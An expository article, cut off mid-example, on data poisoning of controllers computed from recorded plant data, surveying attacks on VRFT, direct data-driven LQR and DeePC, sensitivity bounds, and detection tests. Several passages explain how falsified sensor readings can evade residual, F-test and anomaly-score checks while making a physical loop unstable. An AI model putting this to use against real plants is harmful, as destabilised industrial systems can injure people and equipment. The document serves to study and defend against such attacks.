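# Parameter constraints and adversarial training as defences for controllers learned from poisoned data

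## How a controller is fitted from data and how poisoning reaches it

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a machine or process into commands for its motors, valves or heaters. Engineers have traditionally derived such rules from a physical model, but for a robot, or for anything with complicated fluid flow, building the model can be the slowest and most expensive step. A data-driven controller avoids some of that work. The engineer records the inputs and measurements from an experiment and computes the controller from them, with or without first fitting a model. In data poisoning, an attacker alters that recording before the controller is computed, aiming for a controller that performs badly on the real system or makes it unstable.

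An engineer can defend against poisoning by guarding or screening the recordings, restricting the parameters that the fit may return, designing for every alteration up to a given size, or using adversarial training. Adversarial training fits the controller to do well under the worst alteration that a search can find within a stated bound. Judging any of these defences requires a little control theory, most of which can be shown with a single-state plant.

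### The system, the feedback law and the cost

Most of the research concerns a linear system that moves in discrete steps:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

Here x(t) is the state, a list of n numbers (positions, speeds, tank levels) that describes the system at step t, and u(t) is the list of m commands that the controller sends. The matrix A describes how the system moves without commands, and B describes the effect of the commands. State feedback sets u(t) = Kx(t) for a fixed matrix K, called the gain. Substituting this into the first equation gives x(t+1) = (A + BK)x(t). The system together with its controller is called the closed loop, and A + BK is the closed-loop matrix. The loop is stable if the spectral radius of this matrix, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1, because every starting state then shrinks towards zero. If the spectral radius is above 1, almost any small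 disturbance grows until something saturates or breaks.

Many gains usually stabilise a given system, and some perform much better than others. The standard way to rank them is by a quadratic cost, the sum of xᵀQx + uᵀRu over all future steps, where Q weights deviation from the target and R weights control effort. The gain with the lowest cost is the linear-quadratic regulator. Nominal performance is how well a controller does on the true system without any attack. A convenient measure of it is relative control performance, which is the controller's cost divided by the optimal controller's cost. A value of 1.00 is optimal, and higher values are worse.

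Now take the plant

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t),

a toy invented here for illustration, with no published experiment behind it. Left alone, its state grows by 20% a step. With u(t) = Kx(t) the closed-loop matrix is the single number 1.2 + K, so the loop is stable only for K between -2.2 and -0.2. If control effort is free, K = -1.2 is best, because it brings any state to zero in one step. (With equal prices on state and effort the best gain is milder, about -0.79.) At K = -2 the loop is still stable, but the state changes sign at every step and dies away slowly, and with effort free the cost is 2.78 times the optimum.

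The engineer does not know a = 1.2 or b = 1, the number that multiplies u(t), so the engineer estimates both from a recording and sets K = -(estimate of a)/(estimate of b). If the estimate of a is right but the estimate of b is 0.5, then K = -2.4. In the estimated model, the closed-loop number is 1.2 + 0.5 × (-2.4) = 0, as intended. On the real plant it is 1.2 - 2.4 = -1.2, so a state of 1 goes to -1.2, then 1.44, then about -1.73, and keeps growing in magnitude without limit.

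An attacker can produce that error by changing only two readings. Suppose the experiment starts at x(0) = 1 and applies the inputs 0, 1, 0. The true readings are 1, 1.2, 2.44 and 2.928. If the attacker replaces the last two with 1.94 and 2.328, the recording fits a = 1.2 and b = 0.5 exactly, leaving no fitting error to arouse suspicion. The attack is crude, since each false reading is about 20% off.

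### Three fitting methods

This method of estimating first and designing afterwards generalises directly. *Formulas for Data-driven Control* (De Persis and Tesi, 2019) collects the recorded inputs in a matrix U, the states in X, and the states one step later in Z, so that clean data satisfy Z = AX + BU. Least squares then recovers A and B exactly, provided that U and X stacked together have full row rank. To ensure this, the inputs must vary enough, and engineers call such data persistently exciting. If the inputs in the toy experiment had all been 0, b could not be recovered from the recording. The minimum is (m+1)n + m samples, which is only three for the toy plant.

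The attacks and defences in the literature mostly concern methods that never write the model down, and three of them come up repeatedly.

Virtual reference feedback tuning, or VRFT, is the oldest. Savaresi, Campi and Lecchini-Visintini (2002) published it in *Automatica* under the title *Virtual reference feedback tuning*. The engineer first specifies a reference model, which describes how the finished loop should respond to a set-point. The engineer then works backwards from the recorded output to the set-point that would have produced it if the loop had already behaved as specified. This set-point is called "virtual" because nobody ever applied it. Subtracting the recorded output from it gives the error that the ideal controller would have received, and the recorded input is what that controller should have sent. The engineer therefore chooses the controller parameters θ to minimise the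 average of (u(t) - K_θ e(t))², where u(t) is the recorded input, e(t) is the virtual error and K_θ is the controller with parameters θ. If the controller is a weighted sum of fixed terms, as the common proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller is, this is ordinary least squares on θ. According to the *Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning home page*, a single set of data from one experiment is enough. Because the virtual error is computed from the recorded output, a false output reading enters the regression and affects θ.

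Direct data-driven linear-quadratic control works on the data matrices. De Persis and Tesi look for a matrix of weights G that combines the recorded transitions so that XG is the identity matrix. The same weights give UG = K and ZG = A + BK, so the engineer can examine the closed loop of any candidate gain without knowing A or B. On the toy plant, 2.44 times the first recorded transition minus 1.2 times the second gives a state of 2.44 × 1 - 1.2 × 1.2 = 1, an input of -1.2, and a next state of 2.44 × 1.2 - 1.2 × 2.44 = 0. The engineer can therefore tell from the recording alone that an input of -1.2 takes a state of 1 to zero.

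Finding the optimal stabilising gain in this way is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem whose constraints require certain matrices to have no negative eigenvalues. Such problems are convex, so a solver finds the global optimum. De Persis and Tesi simulated the method on a batch reactor with four states and two inputs, which is unstable without control. Fifteen noise-free samples gave a gain that matched the one computed from the true A and B to within about 10⁻⁷. But with falsified data, the method is just as vulnerable as one that estimates b first. On the falsified toy recording, 3.88 times the first transition minus 2.4 times the second gives a state of 1, an input of -2.4 and a next state of 0, so the engineer again arrives at K = -2.4.

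The third method, data-enabled predictive control (DeePC), has no fixed gain. Coulson, Lygeros and Dörfler (2018), in *Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, cut the recording into overlapping windows and combine them to predict the system's behaviour. The fundamental lemma of Willems and colleagues guarantees that, if the recorded inputs are sufficiently exciting, every trajectory of window length that a controllable linear system can produce is a weighted sum of the recorded windows. At each step the algorithm chooses weights so that the early part of the sum matches the latest measurements and the later part best meets the control objective within the limits on inputs and outputs. It applies the first one or few planned inputs, then measures and plans again. For a linear system without noise, the resulting inputs are identical to those of model predictive control, which plans with an explicit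 model.

DeePC uses both the old library and fresh measurements while it runs. An attacker who alters the library corrupts every prediction the controller makes. Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) study this case in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* and assume that the fresh measurements are clean.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The attacker moves first and the designer second, but the attacker's choice depends on what the designer will do with the data. Write D for the clean recording, Δ for the alteration and K(D + Δ) for the controller that the designer computes from the altered recording. The attacker's problem is

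maximise over Δ: the harm that K(D + Δ) does on the true system,
subject to: the size of Δ is at most ε,
where K(D + Δ) solves the designer's own fitting problem on D + Δ.

*Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) formulates data poisoning as one optimisation problem nested inside another. To Russo and Proutiere's knowledge, it was the first analysis of data poisoning for such methods. They took the idea from supervised learning, where researchers had already shown that slight changes to a training set can ruin a classifier. An attacker targeting a classifier can try to raise the rate of wrong labels, but control data have no labels, so the attacker must choose another measure of harm. The attacker also has two linked signals to alter, the inputs and the outputs.

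Harm can mean a higher control cost or an unstable loop. In *Adversarial Destabilization Attacks to Direct Data-Driven Control*, Sasahara (2025) has the attacker maximise the spectral radius of A + BK directly. The perturbation bound ε is the largest change the attacker is allowed to make. Its meaning depends on how the size of the change is measured, so a value from one paper does not carry over to another. Sasahara mainly limits the change to any single entry of the data, but also considers a limit proportional to the size of each data matrix. Russo and Proutiere limit the total size of the change and, separately, the share of samples the attacker may alter.

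The problem is hard to solve exactly because the outer optimisation is generally not convex, even if the inner fit is. Attackers, and researchers simulating them, therefore use gradient ascent. They compute how a small change in the data shifts the controller and how that shift changes the harm, then alter the data in the direction that increases the harm fastest. This search leads to a local optimum, so failing to find a damaging alteration does not prove that none exists. Tests of a defence that rely only on such searches have the same limitation.

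### What the attacker knows and can change

Recorded data can be altered at several points before the controller is fitted. Sasahara mentions a network intruder who changes the data in transit, and malware on a data logger that changes them in storage. The measurements are a better target than the inputs because the designer chose the inputs and may notice if they differ, as Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*. Their attacker therefore alters only the recorded states. The attacker in Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026), *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, does the same. This attacker intercepts readings between the sensor and the logger, must falsify each one as it passes without seeing the rest of the experiment, and is gone before the controller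 goes into service.

Assumptions about what the attacker knows vary more widely. A white-box attacker knows the plant, the fitting method and the data, and researchers use this case to find the worst possible outcome. A gray-box attacker lacks some of this knowledge. Digge and colleagues assume the least knowledge. Their attacker has the recorded data but does not know A, B or the design method, and relies only on the designer choosing a gain that stabilises whatever system the altered data describe, as any competent engineer almost certainly would.

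| Work | What the attacker knows | What the attacker alters | Limit on the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russo and Proutiere | The fitting problem and the data, but not the plant | Recorded inputs and outputs | Total size, and share of samples |
| Sasahara, white-box | Plant, design method and clean data | Recorded inputs and states | ε on every entry |
| Sasahara, gray-box | Plant and design method, but not the exact data | Recorded inputs and states | ε on every entry |
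| Digge and colleagues | The data only | Recorded states | No cap on size; the result must fit some controllable system |
| Tsuboi and colleagues | Plant, design method, and the detector in use | State readings, as they arrive | The detector's anomaly score must stay the same |
| Shinohara and colleagues | Everything | Outputs in unprotected storage | None |

The last column matters most for a defence. A guarantee that holds up to ε is useful only if real attackers stay below ε, and the engineer can't check this directly without the clean recording, which they don't have. Tsuboi and colleagues object to size limits for the related reason that a detector can catch a small change but miss a large one designed to evade it.

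### Random noise and false readings during operation

Every real recording contains errors, and control engineers have long had ways of handling them. Garcia and Bazanella (2020), in *VRFT with ARX controller model and constrained total least squares*, note that ordinary noise already biases the least-squares fit in VRFT, and that instrumental variables, a standard statistical remedy, remove the bias. De Persis and Tesi added random measurement noise to their batch-reactor data. With noise of order 0.01, the method consistently returned stabilising gains. With noise of order 0.1, enough to change the first digit of some readings, it still did so in more than half the cases.

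Those figures are not evidence about attacks, because noise is not aimed at causing harm. De Persis and Tesi observe that the harm depends on the direction of the error as well as its size, and that a large error which happens to evolve like a genuine trajectory of the system can do less damage than a small one that does not. In the toy plant, with a estimated correctly, the engineer's formula gives a stable loop for any estimate of b between about 0.55 and 6. Overestimating b fivefold makes the controller sluggish but leaves the loop stable, whereas halving b makes it unstable. Random errors fall on both sides of the true value and most do little harm, but an attacker needs only errors that lower the estimate.

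False readings can also reach a controller that is already running. Most older work on the security of control systems concerns these operating-time perturbations, under names such as false data injection. Poisoning differs in that its effect can persist after the attacker leaves. Suppose the toy plant runs with the good gain, K = -1.2, and someone adds a constant d to every state reading. The true state settles at -1.2d, which may be harmful but is bounded, and it returns to zero one step after the false readings stop. With the poisoned gain of -2.4, the state grows by 20% a step even when the readings are perfect, and this continues until somebody replaces the controller.

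The literature does not always follow this distinction. *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2022) studies an attacker who perturbs the real-time measurements a predictive controller receives at each step, on the grounds that these are less likely than stored data to be thoroughly validated. Despite the title, this is an operating-time perturbation under the definitions used here. A defence against it may give no protection to a controller computed from falsified stored data.

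### Two questions for every defence

A defence is judged by which attacks it stops and how much it worsens control when the data are clean. Researchers usually measure the first by the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the controller fitted from poisoned data makes the true system unstable, and the second by relative control performance with no attack present. Neither measure is much use alone. An engineer could reduce the attack success rate to zero by ignoring the data and installing a cautious gain already known to be safe, if there is one, but would then have no reason to collect data.

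Suppose the engineer with the toy plant limits the gain to a magnitude of 2. The attack that halves the estimate of b now yields K = -2 rather than -2.4, and the loop stays stable at 2.78 times the optimal cost. On clean data the limit changes nothing, since the gain is -1.2. But an attacker who inflates the estimate of b to 8 gets K = -0.15, which is within the limit, and the state grows by 5% a step. The limit is also harmless on clean data only because a is 1.2. If the true a were 3.5, every stabilising gain would lie between -4.5 and -2.5, so the limit would make the plant impossible to stabilise even without an attack.

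## How far small changes in the data can move a controller

Before choosing a limit on the gain, or any other defence, the engineer needs to know how large a falsification has to be to do damage. That depends a good deal on the size of the input used in the experiment. In the toy plant, the input was 1, and the attacker halved the estimate of b by shifting two readings by about 20%. With an input of 0.1, the true readings would have been 1, 1.2, 1.54 and 1.848, and shifting the last two by about 3% would have been enough. With an input of 10, the attacker would have had to shift them by 44%. When the input is weak, b contributes little to the readings, so a small falsification can cancel half of its contribution.

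### A bound on the shift in the parameters

Russo and Proutiere derive a general version of this for VRFT. Suppose the controller is a weighted sum of n_k fixed terms. The engineer feeds the virtual error through each term and writes the results as the columns of a matrix Φ, with one row per sample. The fit then chooses the weights θ for which Φθ comes closest to the recorded inputs u:

θ = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀu

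An attacker changes the inputs by at most δ_u and the outputs y by at most δ_y, both measured as the square root of the sum of squares. The fit now returns θ′ instead of θ, and the bound is

‖θ - θ′‖ ≤ γ √n_k (‖y‖ δ_u + ‖u‖ δ_y), where γ = σ_max(T) / σ_min(ΦᵀΦ).

The matrix T converts recorded outputs into the entries of Φ. It depends on the reference model and controller terms that the engineer picks. Its largest singular value, σ_max(T), is the most it can amplify a signal. The denominator σ_min(ΦᵀΦ), the smallest singular value of the regressor product, is small when some combination of the controller terms produced almost no response in the experiment. The data then hardly constrain that combination, so a small falsification can move it a long way. The shift therefore grows with the size of the change and the number of parameters, and shrinks as the data become more exciting.

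An engineer who has not yet run the experiment can influence the denominator. *Robust Fundamental Lemma for Data-driven Control* (2022) gives a rule for choosing inputs that keep the smallest singular value of a closely related data matrix above a chosen level. *Noise Sensitivity of the Semidefinite Programs for Direct Data-Driven LQR* (2024) proves that, for random Gaussian inputs, this singular value grows with the square root of the recording's length.

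If the attacker's total change is fixed, the bound shrinks as the recording grows. A longer recording helps much less if the attacker can change the inputs by a fraction ε_u of their norm and the outputs by a fraction ε_y of theirs. The right-hand side then becomes γ √n_k ‖u‖‖y‖ (ε_u + ε_y). For a longer recording of the same kind, ‖u‖‖y‖ and σ_min(ΦᵀΦ) both grow roughly in proportion to its length, so the bound hardly changes. Doubling every signal multiplies both by four and leaves the bound the same. Against this kind of attacker, the engineer needs more varied data or fewer parameters.

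The true shift can also exceed the bound. With a single sample, a single parameter and T = 1, the fit is θ = u/y. If u and y both equal 1, an attacker who halves the output moves θ from 1 to 2, a shift of 1, but the formula allows only 0.5. The proof assumes that the attacker's change cannot reduce σ_min(ΦᵀΦ), and halving the output does reduce it. If the attacker lowers the output by only 1%, the true shift is 0.0101 and the formula gives 0.01, so the formula is a reasonable guide for small changes and for comparing planned experiments. It covers only the shift in the parameters. Whether that shift makes the loop unstable depends on its direction and on how much stability margin the loop had.

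### Exciting data under attack

Russo and Proutiere tested the attack in simulation on a flexible transmission, a standard benchmark for digital control. The controller had six parameters and each recording had 512 samples. One recording came from a short pulse, which they call a step. The others came from random Gaussian inputs, which are persistently exciting. They ran 512 simulations for each combination of limits and counted the unstable closed loops:

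| Recording | Change to inputs | Outputs changed by 1% | 2.3% | 3.7% | 5% | 5.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Step | 10% | 0.78% | 0.58% | 13.9% | 1.56% | 0.78% |
| Step | 20% | 47.1% | 29.7% | 19.8% | 1.76% | 1.56% |
| Exciting | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Exciting | 10% | 0% | 0% | 34.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Exciting | 20% | 0% | 1.75% | 54.7% | 84.2% | 88.9% |

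With exciting data, changes of 10% to the inputs and 5.7% to the outputs made three quarters of the loops unstable, and raising the input change to 20% made 88.9% unstable. The same changes to the step recording destabilised fewer than 2%. This looks like the opposite of what the bound implies, and Russo and Proutiere ask whether informative data may help the attacker. One of their results suggests that it could, because an attacker who can change the inputs by enough can obtain any parameters if Φ has full rank. The engineer also needs full rank for a unique fit.

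The percentages do not show how often an attacker aiming for instability could succeed, because the search behind them maximised the fitting error on the clean data. Any instability was a side effect, so it could fall even as the attacker gained more freedom over the outputs. In the step recording with 20% input changes, it falls from 47.1% to 1.56%. An attacker aiming for instability could do at least as well with a larger allowance, since it includes every smaller attack.

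The step recording also seems to contain nothing random, in which case its 512 simulations differed only in how the search went. If so, the four unstable runs (0.78%) in the 1% column are enough to show that changing the input by 10% and the output by 1% can destabilise a controller learned from that recording. At that level, the search destabilised no controller learned from the exciting recordings, even with the input change doubled. Exciting data therefore held up better against the smallest changes, as the bound would suggest, but did much worse once output changes reached 3.7%. Engineers still need exciting data for a reliable fit, but should not count it as a defence.

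In the rows with untouched inputs, at most one loop in 512 became unstable. The bound does not predict this, because it treats equal percentage changes to inputs and outputs alike. Russo and Proutiere conclude that a strict integrity check on the inputs may reduce the impact of an attack. However, guarding the inputs is not enough. The toy attack changed only readings, and Digge and colleagues prove that if the recorded states alone are changed enough, every gain that stabilises the apparent system destabilises the real one, even if the inputs were persistently exciting. The low figures apply to output changes of up to 5.7%, found by a search with a different goal.

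### Optimised changes and random noise

The usual way to check whether a design tolerates bad data is to add random noise to the data and refit. Russo and Proutiere tried this on the transmission, with white noise amounting to 20% of the inputs, and the fitting error rose far less than it did under the optimised attack.

Sasahara compared the effects of random noise and optimised changes to the data in direct data-driven linear-quadratic control. The six simulated benchmarks were a motor, a vehicle suspension, an inverted pendulum, an aircraft's pitch, a ball on a beam and a system of three connected tanks. For each size of change, Sasahara ran 20 trials with uniform random noise and 20 with changes found by following the gradient of the spectral radius for up to 50 steps. The optimised changes reached a comparable attack success rate at about a hundredth of the size of the noise for the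 suspension and the aircraft, and at about a tenth for the other four systems.

A rough calculation accounts for part of this gap. Suppose the recording contains d numbers that affect the closed loop about equally, and each may move by up to ε. Random errors largely cancel, so their typical combined effect grows with √d. The attacker chooses every sign so that the effects add up, so the total grows with d. If the random errors are uniform, the attacker's effect is √(3d) times the typical random effect. A system with four states and one input has 90 entries in Sasahara's data matrices, which gives a ratio of about 16. This matches the order of magnitude for the four systems with a tenfold gap. It is too small for the suspension and the aircraft, where the controller's response to the data is presumably far from linear. With 10,000 entries the ratio would be about 170, so noise tests may become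 even less informative as recordings get longer.

In the three-tank system, a 0.5% change to the data, which is hard to see on a plot, led to a controller that made a stable plant unstable. Without control, the plant's eigenvalues (poles) are 0.97, 0.96 and 0.90. The controller fitted from clean data reduced the largest pole to 0.0012, but the one fitted from the changed data raised it to 1.0016. The instability is slow, with a disturbance taking about 43 seconds to double at ten steps a second. But the search stops as soon as the spectral radius reaches 1, so a 0.5% change could push the largest pole above 1.0016.

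Sasahara's setting favours the attacker in several ways. It assumes a white-box attacker, and one without the exact recording needs larger changes. The recordings are short, with only twice as many samples as states and inputs combined. The cost function also weights control effort at a hundredth of the weight on deviation, which encourages aggressive gains. This weighting makes a large difference in the toy plant, where the attacker must push the estimate of b below about 0.19 to make the loop unstable if state and effort have equal weight, but only below 0.55 if effort has no weight. However, the fits in the six-system comparison already included a penalty of the kind that Sasahara also tests as a defence, so they had some protection.

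These conditions affect how large a change the attacker needs, but testing with random noise still does not measure exposure to poisoning. A controller that survives random errors of 1% may fail under errors of 0.1% or 0.01% chosen by an attacker, and the noise test does not show which.

Predictive control shows the same gap between optimised and random changes. In *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control*, optimised changes to a simulated quadrotor's recent output readings raised its tracking error on a circular path more than ten times as much as random changes did. A simpler system of masses and springs was less sensitive. These results are for changes made during operation, and changes to the stored data library could have a larger or smaller effect.

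### Longer recordings and partial tampering

Engineers often collect more data when they doubt what they have. Two studies reach opposite conclusions about whether this helps against poisoning, and the difference seems to come from how much of the recording the attacker can alter.

Russo, Molinari and Proutiere (2021), in *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings*, simulated an apartment in the KTH Live-In Lab, a residential test building in Stockholm. They used VRFT to tune a three-parameter controller that kept the temperature at 21 °C by adjusting the ventilation airflow. The recordings contained either 100 samples (15 hours) or 1,000 (just over six days), taken every nine minutes. They also compared two kinds of random input, one that stayed within the ventilation unit's range more than 99% of the time and one that ignored the range, so that the unit limited more than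 60% of the commands to fully open or fully closed. They ran 50 simulations for each combination of recording length and input, and tested each controller over two simulated weeks with one person living in the apartment.

On clean data, three of the four cases gave good controllers every time, while the short recording with cut-off inputs did so 84% of the time. The long recording with cut-off inputs gave the best temperature control, with a typical error of 0.08 °C. Under attack, results from the recordings with cut-off inputs worsened more, and those from the long recording with well-designed inputs also worsened significantly. The short recordings seemed more robust. Good results on clean data were therefore a poor guide to vulnerability to attack. The harm was worse temperature tracking and more oscillation, since the attack was again designed to maximise the fitting error, not to cause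 instability.

Anguluri, Al Makdah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Data-Driven Controllers for Linear Systems*, found that more data did help. They assume that random Gaussian errors hit some entries of the recording, and they bound the probability that the resulting loop is unstable:

probability of instability ≤ 2n exp(-(1 - ρ)² / (2vκ²))

In this bound, n is the number of states and ρ is the spectral radius of the loop fitted from clean data, so 1 - ρ is its stability margin. v combines the variance of the errors with the effect of each altered entry on the closed loop. The condition number κ reflects how sensitive the closed-loop matrix's eigenvalues are to small changes in the matrix. A loop with a wide margin and low sensitivity is therefore likely to stay stable. A matching lower bound exists, and both bounds rely on a linear approximation that holds for small errors.

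They tested the bounds on a simple vehicle model with four states, altering 50 of the 2,000 recorded numbers and simulating 10,000 cases. The lower bound stayed close to the simulated probability. The upper bound was informative only when the errors had a standard deviation between about 0.0001 and 0.0015, and it can exceed 1, in which case it excludes nothing. Because the errors are random, neither bound covers a deliberate attack, as Sasahara's comparison shows.

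Their sensitivity calculation is still useful because it gives the effect of each reading on the controller, so an engineer can find the readings that matter most. In the vehicle example, the largest of these effects fell as the recording grew. If the attacker can alter only a fixed number of readings, a longer recording dilutes the attack. In the KTH study, the attacker could alter the whole recording, within a limit that grew with the size of the data, so there was no dilution. This agrees with how Russo and Proutiere's bound behaves, although the bound does not explain why the longer KTH recordings did worse.

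### Estimating exposure on a particular recording

An engineer can start with the singular values of the regressor product, which take very little computation and reveal parameters that the data barely determine. Estimating the controller's sensitivity directly requires a simulated attack. The engineer uses the recording and a model of the plant to search for the most damaging change to the data within some ε, and raises ε until the closed loop becomes unstable. The engineer can then compare the smallest ε that causes instability with how much an intruder could plausibly alter the data.

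The computation is manageable for small systems. Sasahara's method of differentiating through the controller design takes about half a second per gradient on the six benchmarks, compared with 42 to 100 seconds for plain numerical differentiation. The search should maximise the harm the engineer cares about, because maximising the fitting error gave erratic results on the flexible transmission. It should also start from many points, and the engineer should keep the most damaging result instead of the average. Even then, the true threshold may be lower than the one found.

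The estimate also needs a sound model, and the obvious source is the same recording. If someone has falsified that recording, the test gives wrong results without any visible sign. With the falsified toy recording, the engineer would simulate attacks on a plant with b = 0.5, where K = -2.4 looks ideal and the loop stays stable for any gain between -4.4 and -0.4. On the real plant, K = -2.4 already makes the loop unstable. To get a useful estimate of exposure, the engineer therefore needs at least one recording, or an independent model, that they have good reason to trust.

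## Protecting and screening the data, and what the data alone cannot reveal

An engineer can try to keep attackers away from the recording, or can screen the data afterwards and discard whatever looks false. Screening is cheaper, and most engineers already do some to catch faulty sensors. It works fairly well against careless alterations but much worse against an attacker who knows which tests the engineer will run. If the attacker can rewrite part of the recording freely, no test on the recording alone is certain to find the change.

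### Residuals and outliers

A residual is the gap between a recorded state and the state that the fitted model predicts from the previous step. Outlier removal deletes samples with large residuals or high leverage (those so far from the rest that they pull the fit towards themselves) and refits the model. Each reading ends one step and starts the next, so one false reading disturbs two residuals. In the toy plant, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), raising a single reading by 0.1 changes one residual by 0.1 and the next by -0.12. The engineer has to delete both steps, but the opposite signs are also a clue that the reading is false, because neighbouring residuals should be uncorrelated in clean data.

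The falsified toy recording offers no such clue, because it fits the false plant exactly and there is nothing to delete.

Real recordings contain noise, which gives an engineer more to test and an attacker more to hide behind. Russo (2022), in *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, works out what an alteration looks like in that case. Suppose a random disturbance w(t) hits the plant at each step. If an attacker changes the states by Δx and the inputs by Δu, the recording looks as if the true plant had received the disturbance

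w(t) + Δx(t+1) - AΔx(t) - BΔu(t).

The true plant remains compatible with the altered data only if the engineer considers all of these implied disturbances possible. Gaussian noise has no maximum, so an engineer who assumes it never rules out the true plant, though it may look very unlikely. If the engineer assumes a maximum, an alteration can exclude the true plant. In the falsified toy recording, the implied disturbances are 0, -0.5 and 0, so an engineer who believes that no disturbance exceeds 0.1 in magnitude would reject the true plant and keep the false one. A design that stabilises every plant compatible with the data would then give no guarantee for the true plant.

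### Passing the classical tests

Someone who can change the stored inputs may replace them with fresh random numbers from the same distribution. These pass any test on the inputs alone but are unrelated to the recorded states. For a stable plant, the least-squares estimate of B then shrinks to zero as the recording grows. Russo proposes a partial F-test, which checks whether including the inputs improves the fit by more than chance would. At the usual 5% level, an F value above about 3.9 indicates that the inputs matter. For a plant with a = 0.7, b = 0.5 and noise as large as the input, 100 clean samples gave 29.05 and the poisoned ones gave 0.62. With ten times as much noise, even 1,000 clean samples gave only 0.84, so the test would have rejected them too. The engineer chose the inputs, so a simpler defence is to keep a separate copy of them.

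An engineer can look for false state readings by testing the residuals. Russo proves that an alteration chosen independently of the noise raises the variance of the residuals on average, so an engineer who knows how noisy the plant is can test for the increase. By a rough calculation, with a = 0.7 and 200 samples, random changes to the readings become detectable when they are a little over a third as large as the noise. Russo also simulated an attacker who made the residuals as large as possible to spoil the fit, and the variance test easily detected this even when the changes were small.

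But an attacker who knows the tests can treat them as constraints. Russo's stealthy attack maximises the error in the estimates of A and B while limiting the relative change in the quantities an engineer might examine. These are the total size of the states and inputs, the residual variance, the F value, and the correlations between residuals up to 25 steps apart. Russo tested the attack on the flexible transmission used in the earlier VRFT attack, with 500 samples, which gave it 2,504 numbers to adjust. When each quantity could change by 5%, the average error was about 2 for A and 0.15 for B, measured by the largest singular value of the error. The residuals and their correlations showed no sign of the attack, and an outlier test based on leverage found no statistical difference at any of the limits tried.

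This attacker has a lot of access, since it starts from the clean recording and can alter both inputs and states. Russo measured the damage to the model but did not compute controllers from the damaged model, so the experiment does not show how many would have been unstable. It does show that least squares can produce a badly wrong model from data that pass the standard checks.

### Attacks that leave the anomaly score unchanged

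Russo's attack is tuned to one recording. Tsuboi and colleagues later showed that an attacker can preserve a sensible anomaly score exactly for any recording, including readings that have not yet arrived. The score is the smallest sum of squared residuals, weighted by how noisy the plant is, among all models that agree with the engineer's prior knowledge. A high score means that none of these models explains the data.

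In a simulated vehicle suspension, the controller fitted from clean data had a closed-loop spectral radius of 0.924. The score-preserving attack raised this to 2.674, making the loop highly unstable, but its score was zero to within rounding error. A gradient attack that changed the data by a similar amount raised the radius to only 1.234 and scored about 22,000. Random noise left the loop stable, at 0.948, and scored about 60,000. An engineer relying on the score would therefore have rejected the harmless noisy data and accepted the most damaging data.

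A low score shows only that some acceptable plant could have produced the data, so its value depends on what makes a plant acceptable. General properties such as controllability or the spectral radius do not help, because they do not depend on the coordinates used to describe the state, and the false plant shares them with the real one. Knowledge about particular sensors and actuators should be more useful, for example which way a motor pushes a joint, or that one reading is the rate of change of another. The proof by Tsuboi and colleagues assumes that the engineer knows nothing about B, and requires the attacker's false plant to be consistent with whatever the engineer knows about A.

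The altered data also differed a lot from the original data. When Tsuboi and colleagues penalised large changes until the changes were about 40% as large as before, the spectral radius fell to 0.990 and the loop was stable. Checking the readings against a second instrument, or against firm expectations, might therefore reveal the dangerous attacks. The simulation used 15 noise-free samples and assumed that the attacker controlled every state sensor. Tsuboi and colleagues leave attacks on only some of the sensors for future work.

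Anand (2025), in *Stealthy Sensor Attacks Against Direct Data-Driven Controllers*, discusses some less demanding checks. One raises an alarm if the readings are too large relative to the inputs, with a threshold set from short stretches of clean data or from another operating point. Anand proves that an attacker can stay below any positive threshold and still make a destabilising gain a possible result of the fit. The check has no lower limit, so falsified readings always pass if they are small enough. Adding a lower limit would at least narrow the attacker's options.

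The engineer can also check that the stacked inputs and states have full rank, which data-driven design already requires. If the engineer knows that the plant is linear, knows its order and applied persistently exciting inputs, a rank deficiency points to tampering. This check catches only clumsy attacks. The falsified toy recording passes it, and a little sensor noise gives almost any recording full rank. In one of Anand's simulations, an attack passed both the size check and the rank check while raising the control cost from the optimal 61.7 to 244.5, nearly four times as high.

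Anand's third suggestion concerns an attacker who adds the same constant to every reading. If no weighted sum of the recorded inputs and states is constant over time, the biased data always keep full rank. Anand therefore advises the engineer to choose inputs that make some weighted sum constant, hoping that a bias will then break the rank condition, but most biases won't. Suppose the inputs to the toy plant are 1 - x(t), so that state plus input is always 1. A bias of -1 makes the state readings a multiple of the inputs and breaks the condition, but every other bias leaves it intact. In general, this method detects at most one value of the bias.

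Adding a constant term to the model is a better defence against a constant bias. With a bias of 0.5, the clean toy readings become 1.5, 1.7, 2.94 and 3.428, and fitting x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) + c to them returns a = 1.2, b = 1 and c = -0.1. The bias affects only c, where it does no harm. The fit needs data in which no weighted sum of inputs and states is constant, so Anand's input design would prevent this fit.

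### Three limits when the attacker can write anything

Better tests than these may be found, but Shinohara and colleagues prove limits that apply to every test. They assume that the inputs are in protected storage and that each output sensor has its own store, some protected and some not. The attacker can write any values, however large, to the unprotected stores. The engineer knows which stores are protected but does not know A, B or the matrix C that relates the state to the sensor readings.

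An invented example with two tanks shows how the first proof works. At each step, half the water in the upper tank flows into the lower one, half the water in the lower tank drains away, and a pump adds water to the upper tank. The upper level starts at 4 and the lower at 1, and the pump adds 0 in the first step and 1 in the second. Only the lower sensor's readings are protected. The example compares two versions of this plant. In the first, the upper sensor reads the upper level. In the second, it reads the sum of both levels, and an attacker subtracts the lower level from its stored readings.

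| Reading | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower sensor, both plants | 1 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Upper sensor that reads one level, honest | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Upper sensor that reads the sum, honest | 5 | 4.5 | 4.25 |
| Upper sensor that reads the sum, after the attack | 4 | 2 | 2 |

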